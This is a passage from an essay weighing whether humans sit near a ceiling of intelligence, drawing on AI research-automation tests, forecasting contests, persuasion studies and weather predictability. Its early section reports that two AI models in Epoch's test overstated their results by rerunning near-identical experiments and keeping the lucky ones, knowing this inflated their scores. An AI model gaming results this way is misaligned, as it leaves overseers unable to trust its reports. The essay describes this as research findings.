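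### Tasks on which machines did worse

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether an AI model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, SDPO, improves a model by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Fable 5 from Anthropic. Each had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results without internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, equivalent to running one processor for 125 days.

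Epoch measured each new method's improvement over a strong existing method as a percentage of SDPO's improvement over that same method. Sol's method achieved 35% on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. For example, if the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's would have scored 51.5 after the correction. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

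Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and used the ones that happened to turn out well. This can make a useless method look good. If chance typically shifts a score by one point up or down, the best of 20 identical runs will be nearly two points above the average. Both models wrote in their notes that this would inflate their scores.

Lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, and the model still failed to match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably learned about SDPO in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but did not fully match SDPO either.

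This is good evidence that these models were worse at a piece of AI research than the people who had done it. But Epoch compared them with a published success. Many researchers try to improve training methods and most of their attempts are never published, so SDPO may be the best of dozens of human efforts. Epoch's test did not measure how an ordinary researcher with the same budget would have done. Choosing a task at which people were known to have succeeded favors people in the comparison, which is the opposite of the bias from choosing open problems.

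OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of research work. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that delivers models to users. The company's staff could do these jobs, so people were still ahead on much of this everyday work in October, during the same weeks that AI was settling famous mathematical problems.

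A low score can also result from the way testers connect a model to a task. ARC is a set of puzzles that are easy for most people and hard for AI models. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC puzzles rose from 13.3% to a still-low 38.3% when testers changed the setup. The official setup had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions from view. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also struggle.

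An AI's failure is weaker evidence about limits than its success. If a machine does something that no person could do, the human result was not the maximum, and no later test can change that. If it fails, the next model or a better setup may succeed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Some failures are not evidence that people are ahead. Defector mentions that an OpenAI researcher used AI to look for a realistic quantum theory of gravity and did not find one, but no physicist has found one either.

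### Specialists and single agents

A person who loses to AlphaGo Zero can still cook dinner, comfort a friend and file a tax return, none of which AlphaGo Zero can do. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, so victories by different machines do not show that any one machine is more intelligent than a person.

Some invented scores show how much this matters. Suppose there are 100 tasks with equal weight, and that people have held contests with machines on ten of them:

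| Agent | Average score on the ten contest tasks | Average score on the other 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 |
| One specialist program | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten specialists working together | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| General model, weaker than people elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 | 55 |
| General model, equal to people elsewhere | 1 | 0.6 | 64 |

The ten specialists win every contest, but their combined total is only a sixth of the person's. The person also has a higher total than the first general model, which wins all ten contests but is slightly worse than the person at the other 90 tasks. Whether a machine is ahead overall depends mainly on those 90 tasks, which have no contests.

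AlphaZero, which came soon after AlphaGo Zero, had a somewhat more general learning method. The same method reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and the Japanese game of shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

The model behind OpenAI's October results was a single agent with a much wider range. It solved problems in number theory, geometry, graph theory and the theory of computation, with little change to its instructions. Mathematicians rarely work in more than a few of these fields. The objection that machines are only specialists is therefore much weaker within mathematics, but it still applies elsewhere. These problems all had precise statements and proofs that others could check, which most human tasks lack.

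General-purpose models now attempt much of it. The kind of model that writes proofs can also program and hold a conversation, which Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero could not have attempted. General-purpose models have moved from the specialists' rows of the table towards the last two. The published measurements don't show which of those two rows they have reached, and the answer may depend on how much weight one gives to mathematics relative to household chores.

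The objection is also much weaker against the human ceiling claim, which is about all possible agents, not just existing ones. Imagine a person who can use a Go program and nine other specialist programs, and who does everything else as well as before. In the table, the person and programs together score 64, and they would beat the unaided person under any weighting that gives the ten contests some weight. If a computer could run the brain's program, engineers could in principle build a machine with the same abilities. So the contests already make it very likely that some possible agent is better than people across ordinary tasks.

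They do not show that it would be much better. In the example, perfect results in ten tasks raise the total only from 60 to 64. To reach 90 or 95, a machine would also have to do far better than people at the other 90 tasks, and people may already be close to the best possible result in some of those.

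## Tasks in which more intelligence may gain little

Some tasks limit how well anyone can do, however intelligent they are. No player can average more than 50 cents a round in the fair-coin version of the Two Coins Game, and a sensible person can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a brilliant agent has no advantage over a sensible person in either game. If most tasks people care about were like this, human intelligence could be close to a practical upper limit even if far better minds were possible.

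The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and that machines play chess far better than people because they are faster. But they think few real-world mental tasks depend on speed as chess does. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part. In many other tasks, they argue, chance causes an "irreducible error" that no agent can avoid, and people are already close to that minimum.

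Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They were unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

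### What makes an error irreducible

The Brier score, a common measure of a forecast's error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, the best forecast is 70%. Its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A forecaster who answers 60% averages 0.22. Knowing the exact odds reduces the error by only 0.01, and no amount of intelligence can remove the remaining 0.21.

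But the figure of 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a new survey would show that the chance is either 95% or 20%. For the overall chance to be 70%, a result of 95% must come up two thirds of the time. A forecaster who waits for the survey then has an average score of about 0.085, while the minimum for a forecaster without it is still 0.21.

A prediction error limits every agent only if it remains after the agent has gathered all the evidence it could get. Nobody knows how large that error is for elections and wars, but scientists have tried to calculate it for the weather.

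### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

A weather forecast starts from measurements of the atmosphere, which always contain small errors. These errors grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the time of year. If errors double every two days, halving the measurement errors makes forecasts useful for two more days. Making the errors a thousand times smaller takes about ten halvings, so it adds about 20 days. On this assumption, better measurements could keep extending forecasts with no final limit, but each small extension would require a large improvement in measurement.

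In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors grow faster than large ones. A mistake about a single thundercloud can spread within hours, while a mistake about a large weather system may take days to matter. Each halving of the measurement error then adds less time than the one before. In the last column below, which uses invented figures, the first halving adds two days and each further halving adds three quarters as much as the previous one:

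| Measurements better by a factor of about | Extra days if errors always double in two days | Extra days if small errors grow faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 1 million | 40 | 7.97 |
| 1 billion | 60 | 7.999 |

In the last column, even endless improvement would add at most eight days. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this rapid growth of tiny errors the "real" butterfly effect.

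The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Later estimates are slightly longer. One is about 15 days outside the tropics if errors in the starting conditions were a tenth of today's size. Others, based on detailed simulations, are about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

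Vonich and Hakim themselves got useful results much further ahead, but only in hindsight. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model called GraphCast until its forecast fitted what had happened in 2020, which nobody could have done at the time. This reduced the error at ten days by 86%, and some skill remained after 33 days. When they put the same starting conditions into a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%, so many of the adjustments were probably compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

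Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, since tiny errors grow no faster in them than larger ones. This probably makes it easier to steer such a model towards the weather known to have occurred several weeks later, and harder to infer from a match how far ahead real weather can be predicted. The two-week limit on forecasts may be somewhat too low, but these hindcasts do not overturn it.

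The absence of the butterfly effect in AI weather models also seems to explain why their forecasts are so good. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained models on a simplified simulated atmosphere with eight large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. Models trained on every variable at every time step were about seven times worse at forecasting the large variables than models trained on only the large ones at longer intervals. The models trained on coarse data apparently learned how small disturbances affect large-scale weather without the fast-growing errors that come from following each disturbance.

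Today's AI models learn to forecast the weather from about 40 years of records, and they outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well just by learning from past data. One estimate was that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records.

### An extra day of warning

Even when a task has a limit, there can be much room for improvement below it, as in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes an AI model that predicts a storm's path, strength and wind extent. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the previous 20 years, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

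Researchers had expected accurate forecasts of a storm's strength to require very detailed data. The new model uses a grid with squares 28 kilometres wide, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than traditional models. Its developers do not fully understand why it works so well. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised chip. In 2026 it began generating 1,000 possible futures for each storm instead of 50, which makes it less likely to miss a rare but dangerous outcome.

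Large teams of meteorologists with supercomputers and decades of experience produced the earlier forecasts, and it was still possible to do better. The new forecasts are also compatible with a limit of about two weeks on how far ahead weather can be predicted, because they cover the first few days.

The value of an extra day of warning depends on what people need to do before the event. If evacuating a city takes 60 hours, a reliable warning 48 hours ahead comes too late for some residents, while one 72 hours ahead gives everyone time to leave.

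### AI against expert forecasters

No equation describes how errors grow in a political forecast, so the evidence comes from forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters, the people with the best records, could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Most forecasters are therefore well short of the limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about the best ones.

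ForecastBench is a continuing forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model (lower scores are better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system built by the company Cassi AI ranked above superforecasters on the market questions.

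Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The company also suspects that some AI systems merely copy the markets. One earlier model was given the market prices before it answered, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also lists the old human forecasts as a weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

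*The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. One would expect this if market prices were close to the limit of what anyone could know, but it could also happen if the test had too few questions to detect a small advantage.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a fairer contest. It asks ten of its professional forecasters to answer the same questions as the best AI systems, or "bots", and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast. A negative score means that the bots were less accurate. The scores for earlier tournaments come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results:

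| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In spring 2026 the professionals narrowly beat the bots over a set of 99 questions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

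In September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that one man built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions cover only about the next four months.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with the best human forecasters without clearly passing them. But an improving system has to reach the human level whether or not there is a ceiling there. There would be evidence for a ceiling if AI systems kept getting better at other reasoning tasks for a long time but stayed level with the best people at forecasting. The bots caught up too recently for anyone to have observed this.

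Some of the remaining errors do not look like chance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Claude has since helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise could be bad luck, but a better forecaster could correct a mistake that goes in the same direction every year.

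AI systems also have weaknesses that are probably fixable. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, mentions that these systems cannot always open web pages that people can read. The forecaster once thought human judgment would keep people ahead, but now suspects that people often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. Astral Codex Ten reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI did much worse on questions about what would follow if some other event happened first, and that experts think it is still behind superforecasters on such questions.

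Even a small advantage can be valuable to someone who uses it many times. A gambler who wins 52% of £1 bets at even odds gains only 4 pence a bet on average. After 1,000 independent bets, the gambler has about an 89% chance of being ahead, and after 10,000 a profit is almost certain. An agent that was only slightly better than people at each forecast could do much better over thousands of decisions.

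### Contests of persuasion

Persuasion depends on the listener, who may have good reasons for an opinion or may not want to discuss it. Until recently it was unclear how close skilled persuaders were to the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

Two large sets of experiments in December 2025 measured how much a conversation with AI could change political views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that the study had more than 42,000 British participants, whose views moved an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in the other experiments, which concerned elections, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost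 four points towards Kamala Harris and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. After a month, about half the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States.

These results show that AI can persuade, but not that it does so better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that AI could be as persuasive as people, though its success depended strongly on the setting.

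In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested AI against much stronger opponents, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. The experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was still reliably more persuasive, even after the experts had practised against it and seen what it would have said at key moments in their own conversations.

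The AI's advantage seems to come from giving listeners more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and write messages of human length. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas outside games. Even in conversation, which doesn't seem to need rapid calculation, a persuader who can find and write out ten relevant facts while the listener waits has an advantage over one who can find three.

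In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising company at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to act against their own self-interest, so this result does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. None of these experiments tried to persuade anyone to do something harmful, and researchers could hardly do so ethically. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be, but the evidence on persuasion does not support that.

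The experiments do count against the broader claim that people are close to the limit wherever chance and other people's choices affect the result. Professional canvassers raise money for a living, and a machine raised far more than they did.

Simon doubts that the results will carry over fully to politics, because experiments pay people to listen, while campaigns find it hard to get their attention. He cites an estimate that AI would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving of 25% to 52% is much less dramatic than the result for donations.

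Scarce attention limits how many people a persuader can win over, but a more persuasive AI can still win over more than a human can. Suppose only 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 will listen to anyone. A canvasser who persuades one listener in ten wins over 100 people, or 0.1% of the city, and an AI that persuades three in ten wins over 300, or 0.3%.

### Minds, tools and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people owe their power more to technology than to intelligence. Modern humans have much the same biology as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. The two write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

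*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes "intelligence", the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, including with technology. Human techne has improved enormously over history, while human intelligence has changed little. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that if machines overtook people in techne, the process would probably be gradual, since machines would pass the people with the least techne long before those with the most.

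That may well be right about speed, but it gives little support to the idea that human intelligence is an upper limit. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which is closer to techne than to what Jebari and Lundborg call intelligence. By that definition, people have already become far more intelligent with almost the same brains, and nothing suggests that they have stopped. Part of the gain now comes from AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. People with the assistant were evidently closer to the limit than those without it.

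Machines can also use libraries, laboratories and other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can use the same machines, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. But they also observe that a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, so the team's strength comes from the program.

Institutions and experiments slow down every agent. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy. A more intelligent agent might choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but it would still have to wait for the results, as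 Pinker pointed out about clinical trials.

One of their own examples shows why it is hard to tell whether a prediction failed because of a limit of the world or because of a mistake. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Someone who looked only at the hospital results might have thought sepsis was largely unpredictable, when part of the problem was a badly chosen clue.

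### Ways around a limit

An agent that cannot get any better at a task may still have other ways to reach its goal. Suppose that a late frost has a 20% chance of destroying a farmer's £10,000 crop each spring, and that covering the plants costs £1,000 and protects them completely. Nobody can forecast the frost early enough for the farmer to decide whether to buy covers. The farmer has these options:

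| Method | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | £2,000 |
| Buy covers every year | £1,000 |
| Buy covers only when a perfect forecast predicts frost | £200 |
| Plant a hardier variety that costs £100 more | £100 |

The hardier variety costs less than even a perfect forecast would. The weather is still as unpredictable, but the farmer no longer needs to predict it. An agent that could breed such a plant would be far more useful here than one that could forecast frost slightly better than people do.

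Agents can also make the world easier to predict. The temperature outside a house at noon in two months' time is very hard to predict, but anyone with a heater and a thermostat can predict the temperature inside. Similarly, a government can build a dam instead of trying to forecast every flood.

In forecasting, a more capable agent can look for better evidence or invent a better way to learn. Hindustan Times reports that the British company Mantic gives its AI data that others can't easily get because it is behind paywalls. Developers can also test an AI on questions about the past while hiding the outcomes, then change its instructions and repeat the test. People can't practise on the same question this way because they can't forget the answer once they have learned it.

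All these methods have drawbacks. Breeding a plant takes years, and a dam may flood somebody's home. Opponents can also respond, so a campaign that finds a better argument may soon face a better reply. Sometimes the rules make the limit unavoidable. A player in the Two Coins Game who could choose how the coins landed would win every round, but would no longer be playing the same game.

How close people are to a limit therefore depends partly on how narrowly one describes the task. "Predict the frost" may leave almost no room for improvement, while "get a good harvest" leaves much more. The broader goal has a limit too, because a harvest cannot contain more energy than the sunlight its field receives, but ordinary crops store only a small fraction of that energy.

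## What follows from "no known upper bound"

We can calculate the limit that sunlight sets on a harvest, but for most other goals, and for intelligence as a whole, nobody has worked out how much better than people an agent could be. Some people conclude that there is no limit. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI, and says he finds no evidence for this assumption.

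The premise "no known upper bound" needs correcting, because some bounds are known. AIXI achieves the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's Υ, and current physics implies that there is a best possible agent for any fixed amount of memory. But nobody has found a general bound close to the human level, or worked out how the best physically possible agent would compare with people. The better people have searched for a bound near the human level, the stronger the evidence that none exists.

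### When a failed search counts as evidence

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Logic textbooks commonly treat this as a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. The second argument is good if thousands of patients took the drug and doctors looked carefully for side effects. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) had already concluded that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

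How much we can infer from something's absence from a record depends on how complete the record is. If a railway timetable does not list Hatfield among a train's stops, the train almost certainly does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. Hahn and colleagues also imagine an office picnic whose organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. If everyone in the office has replied, Smith is coming, but if nobody has replied, the report is no evidence either way.

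In one of their experiments, 73 people rated how convincing various arguments were, from 0 to 10. Arguments that something was the case averaged 4.53, and arguments that it was not averaged 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much bigger difference, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones. These ratings can't prove which arguments are good, but they fit the idea that the quality of a search matters more than whether it found something.

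*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out when a failed search lowers the probability of a claim. The searcher must not already be certain of the claim, the missing evidence must be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and the searcher must take account of everything else they know. For example, a lack of tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend covers up every track or if nobody looked. Stephens adds that these conditions determine which way the probability moves, but not how far.

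### How far the probability should move

A simple rule gives the size of the change. Suppose that a bound exists with probability p, and that a search would find an existing bound with probability d. Suppose also that the search never reports a bound that isn't there. The search can fail because there is a bound and it missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because there is no bound, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd, so after a failed search the probability of a bound is

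p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

One can check this by counting. Imagine 1,000 cases, 500 of which have a bound. A search with d = 0.9 finds 450 of the bounds and misses 50. It therefore fails in 550 cases, and 50 of these, or 9%, have a bound. A search with d = 0.05 finds only 25 bounds. It fails in 975 cases, of which 475, or 49%, have a bound. The first search should change someone's mind and the second should hardly affect it:

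| Probability of a bound before the search | After failure, d = 0.05 | After failure, d = 0.5 | After failure, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Many poor searches can add up to a good one. If each has a 5% chance of finding the bound and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of 45 finds it is about 90%. But researchers often share methods and blind spots, and in that case further failed searches add very little evidence beyond the first.

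### Which value of d fits intelligence?

There may be no agreement on how much evidence a failed search provides. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens, 2008) discusses an expedition that looks for fossils of an animal intermediate between two known species. If it finds one, the animal existed. If it finds none, the strength of the evidence against the animal's existence depends on how likely the animal was to leave fossils and how likely the expedition was to dig in the right place. Experts can disagree about both, and then they can't tell whether the animal probably never existed or whether they haven't looked nearly hard enough. Strevens was replying to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, but often very weak evidence.

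The search for a bound on intelligence has the same problem. A mathematician could prove a bound, as OpenAI's model did for one way of multiplying tables of numbers. But to prove that no agent could be much better than people at medicine, the mathematician would need an exact mathematical description of medicine and of what people can do in it. Engineers could find a bound by building machines in very different ways and finding that they all level off at the same point. This works only if the machines reach the bound, and until recently no machine came near the human level across a wide range of tasks. Some searches have found limits for particular materials, such as the limits on neurons in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, but these do not apply to minds in general.

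For a bound well above the human level, 0.05 therefore seems a much better guess for d than 0.9, and even 0.05 may be too high. Experts can also overrate their searches. For example, the exponential time hypothesis lasted 27 years before AI models proved it false.

The value of d also depends on where the bound is. Someone who lowers a ten-metre rope into a lake and doesn't touch the bottom has learned that the lake is more than ten metres deep there. They have not learned that it has no bottom. In the same way, a failed search for a bound on intelligence is mainly evidence against a bound within reach of the search. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that the top of the scale is just above the best people, a 25% chance that it is far above them, and a 50% chance that there is no top. A search would find a nearby top nine times out of ten and a distant one never. If it fails, the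 probabilities change as follows:

| Where the top is | Before | After the search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Just above people | 25% | 3% |
| Far above people | 25% | 32% |
| No top | 50% | 65% |

A nearby limit is now very unlikely, but there is still a 35% chance that the scale has a limit somewhere. Someone who infers "there is no limit" from "we have found no limit" treats the second and third rows as the same.

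### One counterexample and an endless list

The two claims about intelligence also need different kinds of evidence. A single agent far more intelligent than every person would refute the claim that human intelligence is the upper limit. But a finite list of increasingly intelligent agents can't prove that intelligence has no upper bound, because the last agent on the list might be the most intelligent one possible.

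An endless series of ever-better agents could still stay below a modest level of intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh imagines an AI system that improves itself forever, with each improvement half as large as the one before. If it starts at 100 and first gains 50, it goes on to 150, 175 and 187.5, but never reaches 200. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers a similar series, where one generation gains 10%, the next 5% and the next 2.5%. If this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%. In both cases a better agent is always possible, so the unboundedness claim is true, but the improvement would not be dramatic.

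Observation can't refute the unboundedness claim either. If engineers fail to improve on their best machine, a method nobody has tried might still produce a better one. It takes a general argument to prove or refute the claim. Leike and Hutter's theorem proves it for computers with unlimited time and memory by showing that for any given program, there is a better one. Physical limits on memory are an argument against the claim for real machines.

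People who expect AI to become far more intelligent than humans do not need to claim that intelligence is unbounded. Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. His argument requires every machine to exceed its designer by at least some fixed amount, but he notes that perhaps 100 such steps would be enough. A hundred steps of 10% each multiply a score by almost 14,000, so a limit that far above the human level would still leave room for everything he predicts. Chalmers considers the assumption that the steps don't shrink the most crucial part of his argument, and he admits that changing the measurement scale can make the argument fail.

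### The same mistake in reverse

Until people built computers, nobody had met anything more intelligent than a person, but this was only weak evidence that nothing more intelligent was possible. It is another failed search, so the rule above applies. Let p now be the probability that minds much smarter than people are possible, and d the chance that, if they are, people would have met one by, say, 1900. That chance was probably small, because nobody then knew how to build such a mind, and the first species on a planet able to ask the question has no smarter species around it. If d was 0.01 and someone started with p at 50%, having met no smarter mind should have lowered p to 49.7%.

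The failures of today's machines are better evidence, because engineers are trying hard to build machines that outperform people. If a machine's victory over people counts against a human ceiling, its failure must count at least slightly in favour of one. Under what Strevens calls the "risk principle", any experiment that could support a claim could also have counted against it. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* describes a notorious breach of this. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But the lack of sabotage had to be evidence against a plot if sabotage would have been evidence for one.

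A machine's failure to beat people can still be very weak evidence of a human ceiling. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of a ceiling in some task, and a 90% chance that an early machine would fail to beat people even without one. A failure would raise their probability of a ceiling from 50% to about 53%, while a clear and large victory would reduce it to zero. AI's failure so far to pull clearly ahead of the best forecasters is therefore only slight evidence of a ceiling in forecasting.

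### Why can't the limit be us?

Kelly argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so intelligence is probably finite too. He asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" The limit might be at the human level or only slightly above it.

It is reasonable to think that intelligence has a limit, but that is no reason to think that people are near it. Speed also has a limit, the speed of light, which is about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

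Kelly's main objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He says that no one can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. This is a serious difficulty for any single scale, and Leike and Hutter's result that no policy is at least as good as another in every environment supports this objection. But it is equally a difficulty for the idea that humans are at the maximum, because that idea also requires a single scale.

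One could instead ask whether people are at the limit of each dimension, and Kelly's own examples show that they are not. He writes that calculators surpass people at arithmetic and search engines surpass them in memory. He also lists kinds of mind that someone might build, including one like a human mind but faster, and one that can create a greater mind, which creates a still greater one. It is hard to see how these minds could exist if people were the limit.

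Kelly's remaining claim is that no single machine will do everything better than people, because every design involves trade-offs. This is more plausible for machines with the same resources as a brain than for machines with a thousand times as many. It also doesn't rule out a machine that is better at nearly everything. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a CITP post on a Princeton University blog, finds Kelly's case unconvincing and calls it almost certain that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence.

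### How far away the limit might be

Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence. But he sees little reason to think that human thinking comes close to those limits, and would be surprised if evolution had recently reached them. He also thinks progress is unlikely to get stuck, as evolution sometimes does, at a design that no small change can improve. He thinks so partly because a mind has so many features to change, and partly because a designer can jump straight to a very different design.

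Walsh is more cautious. He sees no reason to think that people are near a limit, but hardly any reason to assume that the limits must be far above them. In 2016 he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he disputed the idea that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

Walsh suggests that some limits may emerge from complexity itself. His example is Dunbar's number, the idea that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. But this figure comes from a correlation between brain size and group size among primates. Since the limit is higher for larger brains, it is a poor model for a limit that would apply to every mind.

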